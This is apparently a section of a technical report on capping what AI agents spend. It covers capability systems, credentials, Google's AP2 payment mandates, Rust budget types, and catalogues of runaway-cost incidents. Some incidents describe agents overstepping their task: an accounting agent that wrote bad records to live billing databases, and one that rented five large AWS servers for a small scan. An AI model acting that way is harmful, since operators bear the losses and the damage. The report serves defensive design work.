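Most of the controls described so far keep the right to spend separate from the count that limits it. The agent or its harness can use a card or key that gives access to thousands of dollars, and a separate control has to stop it at $500. The prepaid account at Fireblocks is different because it can't pay out more than it contains.

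The case for putting the budget into the agent's authority extends that idea to every budget. If the right to spend is itself a limited object, which its holder can divide but not copy, the system needs no separate rule against overspending. Cash already works this way. Someone with $500 in cash can't spend $540, and handing $200 to a colleague leaves $300. But data is easy to copy, so a digital budget needs some mechanism to make it behave like cash.

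### Capabilities

On most computers, a program asks for a resource by name, and the operating system checks whether the program's user has permission. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, published by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in 1966, described an alternative. In their design, each program has a list of capabilities, which are unforgeable references that also grant permission, as in Agent libOS. The operating system keeps the list where the program can't edit it, and the program refers to a capability by its position in the list, so it can't gain access to a file by guessing its name.

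A program can pass a capability to another program, or attenuate (weaken) it first, for example by passing on permission to read a file but not change it.

Gateways rely on a label from the harness to tell which run a request belongs to, and capabilities help with this problem. If each budget is a separate capability, the agent has to present one to spend anything, and the amount comes out of that budget.

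Most capabilities have no limit on quantity, though. An agent with a capability for a checkout tool can use it any number of times, and if the agent passes the capability to a sub-agent, both can use the tool. A capability can limit the total only if it refers to an object that holds a balance and reduces it with each use.

### Storage banks, meters and scheduling contexts

KeyKOS, an operating system that grew out of 1970s work at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare, had such objects for storage and processor time. A program could get storage only from a space bank for which it held a capability. It could also create a smaller bank inside that one, with its own limit, and give another program access to it. Storage taken from the inner bank also counted against the outer bank.

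A meter did the same for processor time. A program could run only if it had a meter with time left. Meters formed a tree, and as a program ran, the kernel deducted the time it used from its meter and every meter above it. When a meter reached zero, the programs that depended on it stopped until someone added time. If the purchasing agent's meter had held 60 seconds, the agent and its 14 child processes would have shared those 60 seconds. Linux control groups count the same total but need a supervisor to enforce it.

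seL4, a more recent kernel built on capabilities, controls processor time through scheduling contexts. Each has a budget and a period, such as 10 milliseconds in every 100, and a program without one can't run. Because the budget refills every period, this is a rate limit and doesn't cap the total.

seL4 also lets a program lend its scheduling context. When a program asks a shared service to do some work, the service can run on the caller's time instead of its own. An agent could similarly attach a budget to a request when it calls a sub-agent or a paid tool, so that the cost falls on the task that caused it.

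Unlike most kernels, seL4 is also small enough to verify, as Anderson required. In 2009 its developers published a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. They added scheduling contexts later, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### Splitting a $500 purse

Mark Miller, Chip Morningstar and Bill Frantz applied the idea to money in *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000). Their purse is an object with a private balance, and only the holder of a separate object, the mint, can create new money. Suppose the company's mint creates a purse with $500 and gives the purchasing agent a capability for it. The agent wants to give $200 to a sub-agent that buys stationery:

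1. The agent asks its purse to create a second, empty purse in the same currency.
2. It asks the new purse to take $200 from the old one.
3. The new purse requests the money through a private channel that only purses from the same mint can use. The old purse checks that it holds at least $200 and reduces its balance to $300, and the new purse then increases its own to $200.
4. The agent gives the sub-agent a capability for the new purse and keeps the old one.

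The sub-agent can make two $90 purchases, which leave $20. A third fails, even though the agent still has $300. When the sub-agent finishes, the agent can move the $20 back and have $320. At every point, the two balances and the money already spent add up to $500.

The sub-agent can still copy its capability for the purse, but the copy draws on the same balance. If it shares the purse with another sub-agent, they have $200 between them.

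A purse still enforces the budget rule, in another form. It stores what is left, *R* = *B* − *S*, and approves a payment of *c* only if *c* ≤ *R*. Paying and checking are now the same operation, so no one can spend without triggering the check. Someone still has to run the purse's code and store its balance where the agent can't alter it, so the purse is itself a ledger.

Dividing money in advance can also block useful work. Suppose the agent now needs a $310 chair, and the sub-agent will use only $50 of its $200. The two need $360 in total, which is under $500, but the agent can't buy the chair until the sub-agent returns some money. A shared budget would avoid this, but then one faulty sub-agent could spend all of it.

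### Credentials with built-in restrictions

A purse works only if the seller can reach the object that holds the balance. When agents and tools belong to different companies, developers often prefer a credential that contains its own restrictions, so that a tool can check them by reading the credential.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are a well-known example. The issuer computes a signature *s*₀ from a secret key *k* and the credential's identifier. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction *r*, such as "only before 5 p.m.", by computing a new signature from the old one:

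> *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier), then *s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The holder of a macaroon passes on only the newest signature, so the recipient can add restrictions but can't remove earlier ones. The service checks a macaroon by repeating the HMAC calculation with its secret key and testing each restriction.

Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that any service that can check a macaroon can also forge one, because it has the secret key. AIP, a credential system for agents, uses public-key signatures instead. The first block of an AIP credential states the permitted tools, a budget in dollars, how many times agents may delegate and when the credential expires. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block, and verification fails if the block widens the tools or other permissions that agent received. Checking a credential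 takes less than a millisecond even after five delegations, and the system rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests.

None of this limits a total. Suppose the purchasing agent has a credential for "up to $500" and gives a copy to each of two sub-agents. Both copies are valid, so the sub-agents can spend $1,000. The agent could narrow the copies to $300 and $200, but it could also issue a third for $200, because each copy only has to be no wider than the original. For *n* copies with budgets *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, attenuation requires that

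> *b*ᵢ ≤ *B* for each copy *i*

which allows a total of up to *n* × *B*. Conserving the budget requires *b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*, the rule in Agent Contracts. Even one copy can exceed its limit if the service that accepts it has no memory, because each of the six $90 purchases is "up to $500".

AIP has this gap. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that AIP's dollar figure is a ceiling on each credential, and the software that runs the agents has to track the total. The paper adds that two sub-agents can hold identical permissions when only one unit of the budget remains, and neither credential determines which sub-agent may use that unit.

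*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that delegation can't widen authority. Each grant is no wider than its parent, so the last grant in a chain is no wider than the first. But the proof compares a grant only with its ancestors, so it doesn't rule out sibling grants together overspending a shared budget. For budgets, the paper therefore also requires reservations to be atomic across all the delegates, meaning that no other request can intervene between checking the budget and setting money aside.

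One remedy is to keep a single total for a credential family, meaning the original credential and everything derived from it. *FactGate* (2026) does this for a gateway that limits how much an agent can learn from a company's databases. A fact requested by two agents counts once. The gateway compares each credential's ceiling with the family's total. If the family has already obtained 250 facts, a sub-agent with a ceiling of 200 can't obtain any new ones, even if it has made no requests itself. With a purse, the sub-agent would still have its full 200. FactGate also requires a person to approve every derived credential, so agents can't yet delegate by themselves.

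*Bounded Agents* (2026) also combines narrowing with a count. It sets six ceilings for a session, including compute cost and the number of irreversible effects. The ceilings can be lowered but not raised when agents delegate, and infrastructure outside the agents tracks usage. In both designs the credential contains the limit, but a gateway or similar service still keeps the ledger.

### Spending mandates in Google's payment protocol

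Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, lets a user authorise an agent to pay while the user is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that standardisation will continue in working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

The user first approves an open mandate, a signed credential that contains restrictions and names the agent's key. For each purchase, the agent signs a closed mandate for a particular order and presents it with the open one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the credential provider, which releases the payment details, to check that the closed mandate satisfies every restriction. The card network, if one is involved, must do the same.

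One of the restrictions is a budget. AP2's *Payment Mandate* applies the usual rule, *S* + *c* ≤ *B*, and requires the verifier to add each approved amount to the total.

The mandate doesn't record the running total. Its signed text is the same after five $90 purchases as before the first, so the party that evaluates it has to store the $450 total somewhere else. The specification requires this tracking but doesn't describe a ledger that several verifiers share. If a mandate allows two cards from different providers, and each provider counts only the purchases it approved, the agent could spend $500 on each card.

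AP2 also leaves some of the bookkeeping to the agent. In *Agent Authorization*, the agent reduces the scope of an open mandate after it receives a receipt. Another rule forbids the agent to present a further open mandate until the verifier has rejected the previous one, so that it can't use one mandate for several orders. Read literally, this rule also forbids the repeat purchases that a budget is meant to allow. These rules are weak protection on their own, because they rely on an agent that AP2 treats as a potential attacker. *ActWithin* (2026) notes that AP2's implementation guidance adds ordinary code around the agent's signing key to prevent overlapping mandates. Part of the guarantee therefore depends on the harness.

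The budget's units need care too. AP2 expresses payment amounts in whole cents, but its example budget is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. If a company writes 50000 to mean $500 and the verifier reads it as dollars, the agent can spend $50,000.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) found that AP2 did not at the time require verifiers to reject mandates that had already been used. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added protections against reuse. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) identified 48 threats to the new version and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. It still listed mandate reuse, as a medium risk, with a score of 6.3 out of 10 for one agent and 6.7 for several. The score is higher for several agents because they can use the same authorisation at once.

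Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment was available, so their scores don't measure how often such problems occur. Their broader concern is that manipulation before signing can lead a user to approve a higher limit than they intended, which an accurate running total can't correct.

AP2 does not currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it has no equivalent of splitting a purse into $300 and $200.

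Some digital currencies come closer. An owner can grant someone else an allowance through the currency's token contract, the program that records who owns it. The contract reduces the allowance with each payment and refuses any payment larger than what is left. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested payment authorisations on local copies of deployed contract code. An allowance for an exact amount kept total spending within that amount in all 300 trials, but it didn't restrict who received the money and had no expiry date. Many applications ask for an unlimited allowance, which doesn't cap total spending.

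x402's one-time authorisations fix the recipient, amount and expiry, but each covers only one payment. You et al. did not test mandates for recurring purchases, so their results don't establish how well a contract could enforce an AP2 budget.

### Budgets that a compiler refuses to copy

A company can also make a budget behave like cash inside its own program. *Token Budgets* includes a library that does this in Rust, a programming language that tracks which part of a program owns each value. In most languages, a developer can store a $500 budget in a variable and pass it to two sub-agents, giving each a budget of $500. In Rust, passing a value to another function normally moves it, and if the developer tries to use it again, the compiler reports an error before the program can run.

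The library offers three operations on a budget:

- Spend takes a budget and an amount, and returns a smaller budget with a receipt for refunding any unused part.
- Split takes a budget and returns two that add up to it.
- Merge takes two budgets and returns one.

Each operation uses up the budget it receives. After splitting $500 into $300 and $200, the program no longer has the $500 budget, and code that refers to it doesn't compile. Creating a budget from nothing requires a special permission, like the mint's, so a reviewer can find every place in the program that creates one.

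A program may use each budget once or not at all. If a sub-agent crashes while holding $200, that money may become unavailable. The total can shrink but can't grow, which is enough to prevent overspending.

The compiler can't determine what a model call will cost, so while the program runs, the library sets aside the estimated cost before each call and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. The cap therefore depends on the same arithmetic as any other counter, and on the estimate being high enough.

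### The delegation experiment

*Token Budgets* tested what the ownership rules add when several agents share a budget. In each run, three sub-agents made simultaneous calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. The amounts below are in thousandths of a cent. The estimate was 31 per call in every set-up. The actual cost was 23, except in the locked Rust version, where a much shorter prompt cost 1.

| Set-up | Budget | Calls allowed, out of 3 | Total spent | Runs over budget |
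|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter, unsynchronised | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unsynchronised code checked the budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three sub-agents passed the check before any of them had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69. A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and set money aside. With the lock, the first sub-agent reserved 31, which left 29, too little for another reservation.

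With the same budget of 60, all three alternatives to the unsynchronised code stayed within the limit in every run. The split budget did so by refusing every call, because each sub-agent's share was 20 and the estimate for a call was 31. The locked counters allowed one call. With a budget of 80, a locked counter could allow two calls at once, while an equal three-way split would still allow none. With 100, the split budget allowed all three calls, but the unsynchronised code would also have stayed within that limit, because three calls used only 69.

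The model's settings removed nearly all randomness, so the 30 runs were close to repeats of a single run. They show how the error happens but don't measure how often real programs make it. The code was also a small reconstruction of the problem, although the catalogue in *Token Budgets* has 11 entries of this type.

The Rust compiler rejected all three versions of the faulty pattern that the study tested: giving one budget to two sub-agents, copying the budget, and using the original after a split. Python accepted the unsynchronised counter, and the mistake appeared only when the agents overspent.

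This protection covers only code that uses the library. A developer can still call the model provider without a budget, or run a tool that spends money elsewhere. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, and a Python version of the library can detect reuse only while the program is running. The ownership rules also apply only inside the program. If the program sends a $200 budget to another computer, the budget becomes an ordinary message, and a receiver that gets the message twice could create $400 of budget. Zhu and Wang's escrow credits and a protocol called CapLease address that problem.

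The type system protects against programmer error. A developer who gives two sub-agents the same Rust budget gets a compiler error before either has spent anything. The type system doesn't make the cap tighter, though. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates stayed within budget just as reliably, and with several agents, a correctly locked counter did too.

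## What recorded overruns show about missing controls

The usefulness of each approach depends on how agents overspend. *Token Budgets*, the June 2026 study that also produced the Rust library, provides the most detailed evidence. It catalogues 63 confirmed incidents and 47 supporting entries from 21 open-source projects. Press reports and blog posts describe much larger losses, including bills of $50,000 and $47,000, but document them less well.

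### Finding and coding the incidents

Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, looked for overruns in bug reports from open-source projects on GitHub. Khan selected projects that at least 1,000 users had bookmarked and that either offered some kind of budget or token limit or had a bug report about runaway spending. Khan searched the reports for terms such as "infinite loop", "token limit" and "runaway". A report qualified if it gave a loss in dollars or tokens, described how the failure happened, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the wider problem. Of 167 candidate reports, 110 qualified.

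The 47 supporting entries are evidence that controls were missing, but not that anyone lost money. In 28 of them, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was absent or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and five are borderline.

To check the coding, a second person labelled the entries without seeing the original labels. The choices were fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request, and the two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

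> κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of ratings that matched, 0.894, and *p*ₑ is the share expected to match by chance, about 0.35. The result is 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

That figure supports the labels more than it supports the count of 63. The labels mark 82 entries as bugs, but Khan got the 63 confirmed incidents from a separate, coarser grouping that the second rater didn't score.

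The raters agreed much less about what caused each overrun (kappa 0.44), partly because causes overlap. For instance, a retry loop can also make the context grow, so one rater might record the loop and the other the growth.

### Eight mechanisms

Khan sorted the 110 entries by their main cause:

- Retry loops (27 entries): the agent or its harness keeps repeating a step that fails.
- Poor visibility of cost (22): usage figures are missing or wrong, so nobody can tell what a run is costing.
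- Context growth (13): the model reads more and more text at each step. In one project, a component that monitored the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single model call.
- Storage growth (13): the data that the agent's software saves keeps growing, and the cost grows with it.
- No budget feature (12): the framework has no working cap on total spending.
- Delegation to several agents (11): sub-agents working at the same time exceed a budget that each of them checked.
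- Dropped settings (6): the framework silently discards options that the developer set for the model provider.
- Images and other media (6): files take up far more of the context than the developer expected. One image, encoded as text, overflowed the context 31-fold.

Raters agreed reasonably well on only two of these categories, poor visibility of cost (0.78) and images and other media (0.65). Another rater might well have counted fewer than 27 retry loops, so the list is better evidence of how agents overspend than of which way is most common.

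Most of the dollar losses users reported were small compared with those in the press stories. The largest, about $2,150, accounts for much of the catalogue's total. A loop in Claude Code's compaction cost another user $235 in four days, and at least ten other reports described the same pattern.

Khan emphasises that maintainers fixed some of the bugs quickly, a few on the day they were reported. But they had fixed only 27 of the 82. Khan found no bug that was fixed before a user had paid for an overrun. This is partly due to the method, because users whose caps work have no overrun to report.

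### Recurrence and frequency

The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for having had the problem. Nobody knows how many runs these projects' users made, so it is also unclear whether twenty-seven retry loops represent a high or low rate.

Public bug reports also leave out a lot. The catalogue has no entries from closed platforms such as Cursor, and a company that discovers an overrun may deal with it privately. Popular projects attract more reports, which may be why LangChain's projects account for 33 of the 110 entries. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, but agent use also grew over those years.

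To test whether the choice of projects had produced the result, Khan drew a second sample of 20 projects, ranked by popularity under the search term "LLM agent" without regard to cost. Khan collected 3,461 reports, read 186 and found 63, from 12 of the projects, that seemed to qualify (the match with the 63 confirmed incidents is a coincidence). The four main mechanisms appeared again, along with a new one in which rate limits increased the cost.

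This is good evidence that the same failures recur in projects whose developers work independently. It is weaker evidence about individual cases, because one person coded all 186 reports and read the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63. A project counts towards the 12 if even one user reported a qualifying problem, so 12 out of 20 does not mean that 60% of agents overspend.

### An accounting agent and a corrupted value

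The account of the $50,000 bill comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). This Google Cloud report draws on investigations by Mandiant (Google Cloud's security business) and Google's threat-intelligence group. Pogorelec (2026) brought the case to a wider audience in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

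An unnamed global financial company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls and ran up about $50,000 in charges.

These figures imply an average of about $3.33 a call and at least 250 calls a minute. At that pace, a $500 budget would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds. A token bucket with a capacity of 20 calls and a refill rate of 20 calls a minute would still have allowed 1,220 calls in the first hour, costing about $4,100.

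An alert based on the cloud bill would probably have come too late. On AWS, for example, the activity log records a call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data about a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). Actions that AWS triggers automatically at a budget threshold also have to wait for those data. Churchill gives the same reason for checking the limit before each paid action.

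A spending limit would have done less to prevent the other damage. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. Even in 36 seconds, an agent can write many bad records, and doing so may cost almost nothing. Churchill recommends letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. A separate budget for database writes would also have helped.

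### Tracing the $47,000 loop

Articles about runaway agents often repeat another story, in which two agents talked to each other for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. A freeCodeCamp tutorial presents it as fact, alongside a July 2025 loop that cost "between 16,000 USD and 50,000 USD". That range is so wide that it must be an estimate.

The story comes from GetOnStack, the company that had the loss. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* summarises GetOnStack's 2025 account, and RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published the story. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* gives a condensed first-person version.

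In this account, four agents researched market data for users. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had any way to end the exchange. The weekly bills were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400.

Those bills add up to $25,658, $21,342 short of the headline figure. According to ZenML's summary, the team stopped the agents in week four, which leaves the difference unexplained. Data Party THU's wording suggests the agents may have kept running after week four, which could account for the rest. ZenML also points out that GetOnStack was using the story to promote a product that would prevent such losses.

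The same account reports that a different failure cost $1,350 a day instead of the expected $30, because each request used 45,000 tokens instead of 1,000. The higher figure is exactly 45 times the lower one, matching the increase in tokens, so it looks like a calculation rather than a billed amount.

The loop is plausible, since the catalogue contains many like it, but the $47,000 figure can't be confirmed because GetOnStack is its only source.

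If the story is roughly right, even a slow control would have helped. A cap of $100 a day would have limited spending over the 11 days to about $1,100, and a billing alert that arrived a day late would still have left ten days of spending to prevent. For the accounting agent, the same alert would have arrived after all the money was gone.

### Matching controls to causes

*Token Budgets* also includes a test of common controls on a retry loop from the catalogue, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a two-cent budget. Step or turn limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen each let the agent overspend in all 30 runs. So did two controls that track dollars but check the total only after each call, one in the agent's program and one at a gateway. The Rust library, which checks before each call, kept the agent within the budget every time.

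The tiny budget makes the two after-call checks look worse than they are. They let through one call too many, which matters with a two-cent budget but hardly matters with a $500 one. Step limits can allow much larger overruns. In a similar test with a budget of about half a cent, spending under a step limit reached almost 14 times the budget.

The table below is this report's own analysis, not Khan's. A control counts as preventing an overrun if it removes the fault or stops it within a few calls. It counts as only limiting the bill if the fault can continue until the money runs out.

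| Cause | Would have prevented it | Would only have limited the bill | Would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | Harness rule that stops after a few identical failures | Budget in the harness or at a gateway | Cap on the cost of each call |
| Poor visibility of cost | Ledger that takes its figures from the provider | Provider's hard spend limit | Harness budget that relies on the faulty figures |
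| Context growth | Harness limit on the input to each call | Token or dollar budget | Step limit |
| Storage growth | Limit on saved data, such as a disk quota | Spending cap at the storage provider | Budget for model calls |
| No budget feature | Working budget in the framework | Gateway or provider spend limit | Step limit that stands in for a budget |
| Delegation to several agents | Shared ledger with reservations, or a divided budget | Prepaid account or provider spend limit | Separate full budget for each agent |
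| Dropped settings | Gateway check for the setting in each outgoing request | Dollar budget | Output cap that is itself one of the dropped settings |
| Images and other media | Harness limit on the size of inputs | Dollar budget | Limit on the number of calls |

Most of the preventive controls belong in the harness, because it assembles each request and handles each failure. A cap at the gateway or provider would rarely have prevented the fault, but it would have limited the bill in almost every row, including rows where the harness's count was wrong or missing. A company that can add only one control quickly should probably start with that cap, then add the harness rules that stop a fault early.

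Operating-system quotas help with only one of the eight causes, and only when the agent saves its data on the company's own machine. Making the budget part of the agent's authority helps most with delegation. The table does not include the agent's own budget. An agent that knew its balance might have noticed that it was stuck, but none of these cases tests that, and the agents in BAGEN were usually late to recognise that a task was failing.

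The comparison favours the harness partly because Khan looked at bug reports from agent frameworks. These frameworks consist largely of harness code, so the reports mostly concern faults that harness code can fix. A catalogue of disputed card payments or cloud bills would probably give more weight to the payer's controls.

*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose operator asked it to scan a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large AWS servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours in May 2026, and AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

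A budget for model calls would have missed nearly all of this, because an agent needs only a few calls to rent a server. A quota on the operator's own computer would have missed it too. Since AWS logs a new server within minutes but reports its cost only a day later, an alert on new servers would have given the operator a chance to shut them down early. A cloud credential that barred the agent from renting large servers would have prevented the bill.

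## Whether an action's cost can be known before it is taken

The budget rule needs *c*, the cost of the next action, before the agent acts. For a model call, that cost isn't known yet, because the provider charges for output that the model hasn't written. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call with 20,000 input tokens costs 15 cents if the model writes 2,000 tokens and 30 cents if it writes 8,000.

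A system can let a call run and check total spending afterwards, which is too late to stop that call. Or it can set aside the call's estimated cost beforehand, which protects the budget only if the estimate is high enough.

### Checking after each call

A system that checks afterwards starts a new call whenever the recorded total is below *B*. Let *m* be the most that one call can cost and *k* the largest number of calls in progress at once. When the system starts its last call, the recorded total is still below *B*. Any cost missing from that total belongs to a call in progress, and there are at most *k* of those, including the new one. Therefore:

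> final total < *B* + *k* × *m*

Suppose the budget is $5, the recorded total is $4.95, and ten calls start together. All ten pass the check, and the total reaches $6.45 if each call costs 15 cents, or $7.95 if each costs 30 cents, just under the bound of $8.

When an agent makes one call at a time, any overshoot is smaller than the cost of one call, as with the agent in Agent Contracts that ran past its token budget. But if nothing limits the size of a call, a single call can cost many times a small budget. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes a small company's test in which a one-cent ceiling stopped two runs only after their estimated usage had reached 48 and 40 cents. The company's protocol had called this control a reservation, but its records show that the control stopped the runs after they had crossed the limit.

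### Setting the money aside first

A reservation covers the most that a call could cost. If the input has *n* tokens and the caller caps the output at *M* tokens, the reservation is:

> *r* = *n* × input price + *M* × output price

The system also keeps a total, *H*, of reservations for calls still in progress. It admits a new call only if

> *S* + *H* + *r* ≤ *B*

and adds *r* to *H* in the same step. When the call ends, the system settles it by subtracting *r* from *H* and adding the actual cost, *c*, to *S*. As long as *c* is never more than *r*, settlement can't increase *S* + *H*. That sum therefore never exceeds *B*, and neither does *S*, however many calls run in parallel.

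With an output cap of 8,000 tokens, each call in the example needs a reservation of 30 cents. Suppose the agent has spent $4.10 of its $5 and wants to make ten calls, each of which will turn out to cost 15 cents:

1. The system admits three calls, which bring *S* + *H* to exactly $5, and holds back the other seven.
2. The three calls settle at 15 cents each, so *S* is $4.55 and *H* is zero.
3. A fourth call fits, because $4.55 + $0.30 = $4.85. It settles, and *S* is $4.70.
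4. A fifth call just fits and settles, which brings *S* to $4.85.
5. The system refuses the sixth call, because $4.85 + $0.30 is more than $5.

The agent has 15 cents left, which would have paid for the sixth call. Under this guarantee, calls may have to wait for each other, and the budget can end with almost a full reservation unspent. Lowering the output cap, as TokenOps does near the limit, lets the agent use some of the remaining budget. The sixth call's input costs 10 cents, so a cap of 2,000 output tokens would make the call fit.

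### How much to set aside

The input exists before the call, but the caller may not know how many tokens the provider will count in it. The library in *Token Budgets* uses the text's length in bytes as an upper limit on the token count for OpenAI's models. For Anthropic's models, it doubles its estimate, because some inputs in tests had up to 1.88 times as many tokens as estimated. The worst cases involved complicated tool descriptions. Providers can also add text to the input, as Anthropic does with a special system prompt when a model's reasoning feature is active.

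Caching makes the input price uncertain too. An agent that sends the same long text repeatedly may pay a tenth of the normal rate for it, but only if the text is still in the provider's cache. With Anthropic's models, changing the effort setting, which guides how much the model reasons, invalidates part of that cache. A harness that lowers the effort to save money can therefore make the next input more expensive. A safe reservation is calculated as if none of the input will come from the cache.

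*Token Budgets* compares three ways of estimating the cost:

| Estimator | Amount set aside, as a multiple of actual cost | Delay added to each call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte length with a safety margin (the default) | 6.20 on average, median 2.51 | Negligible |
| Adaptive | Median 2.11 | Negligible |
| Exact token count | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

According to the study's summary, the default sets aside four to six times the actual cost. That figure is closer to a mean, while the adaptive estimator's 2.11 is a median, so comparing them overstates the improvement. The two medians differ much less. The default's main weakness is therefore probably that it sets aside far too much for a minority of calls.

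Counting the input exactly gives no information about the length of the answer. A reservation that covers the whole output cap can therefore come this close to the actual cost only when the input makes up most of the bill or the answers nearly fill the cap. The delay also adds up to between 38 and 70 seconds over a run of 40 calls.

Reserving much more than a call costs can leave part of a budget unused. In a trial with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, an agent had 40 small tasks and a budget of five cents. The library let it complete 22 tasks and refused the other 18 after the agent had spent 4.04 cents. An average call cost about 0.18 cents, so the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for five more. But the average reservation was 5.64 times the actual cost, or slightly over one cent, which was more than the budget had left.

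### What the cap tests show

Only the library with reservations passed the two-cent test in the previous section, but as in the delegation experiment, the 30 runs were nearly identical. A better test used 160 runs with two models and four levels of randomness. The library never exceeded the budget and never refused a call it should have allowed.

The four-line Python counter did as well as the Rust version, so the good result came from the reservation, not from Rust. Another Python version, with a cruder estimator, overspent on two providers because it reserved too little.

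An agent held to a very small budget can also end up doing very little. In one reproduction of a real failure, an agent made eight calls for about half a cent under LangGraph's ordinary controls. When it had a budget of the same size but had to reserve money before each call, it stopped after two. Stopping early helped here because the agent was stuck in a loop, but a useful agent would have lost three-quarters of the calls it could afford.

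### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this text as output, but usually hide it or show only a summary. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. *Token Budgets* estimates that hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer.

Reasoning breaks the guarantee if the reservation covers only the expected answer. Suppose the system reserves 15 cents for 20,000 input tokens and a 2,000-token answer, but the model also writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The call then costs 65 cents, and settlement raises *S* + *H* by 50 cents, possibly past the budget.

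*Token Budgets* excludes reasoning models from its guarantee because it assumes that the caller's output cap doesn't cover hidden reasoning tokens. Documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic contradicts this. OpenAI describes its cap as a limit on reasoning and the final answer together, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls its cap a hard limit on the same total. With either provider, the reservation formula works if *M* is the cap that the caller sends.

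Limits on reasoning alone are much weaker:

| Provider and models | Cap on reasoning and answer together | Control over reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, guide written for GPT-5.5 | Yes | Effort levels, which guarantee no token count |
| Anthropic, recent Claude models | Yes | Effort levels, which guarantee no token count |
| Anthropic, some older Claude models | Yes | A token target that the model can exceed |
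| Google, Gemini 2.5 and earlier | Apparently | An upper limit in tokens |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Apparently | Levels |

*Token Budgets* recommends Anthropic's older reasoning setting as a provider-enforced limit, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it as "a target rather than a strict cap". According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, at least one newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, returns an error if the setting is used.

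Google Cloud documents the change from a token limit on reasoning to reasoning levels, and says customers can't turn reasoning off in Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, says less reasoning leaves more of the total output limit for the answer, which implies that the limit covers both reasoning and the answer.

Users' reports suggest that setting a reasoning level is a poor substitute for capping tokens. In *thinkingLevel*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash at the "low" level that used about 64,000 reasoning tokens and returned no answer. About 10% of the calls accounted for 90% of the user's reasoning costs. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, an OpenAI customer turned reasoning off and set a cap of 100 tokens. The model still used all 100 tokens on reasoning, but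 it did not exceed the cap.

A harness can also fail to pass the setting to the provider, as with the lost options in Khan's catalogue. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* warns that its agent software passes a reasoning budget only to certain providers.

A cap that covers reasoning preserves the guarantee but makes reservations larger. OpenAI recommends initially allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At the prices above, that raises each call's reservation from 30 to 72.5 cents, so a $5 budget can support six calls at once instead of 16. *Token Budgets* found reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost in reasoning-heavy work.

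If the cap is too low, the model can use it all up before it writes any answer, and the customer still pays. Shrinking the last call to fit the remaining money is therefore risky. OpenAI also rejects output caps below 20,000 tokens for requests that compact an agent's context, so a long run has to keep enough money in reserve for them.

### Trusting the meter

Settlement replaces the reservation with the cost the provider reports, so the ledger is only as accurate as that report. If the provider reports too many tokens and bills for them, the company overpays, but its ledger matches the bill and the budget still holds. If the provider reports fewer tokens than it bills for, the ledger releases money the company has already spent.

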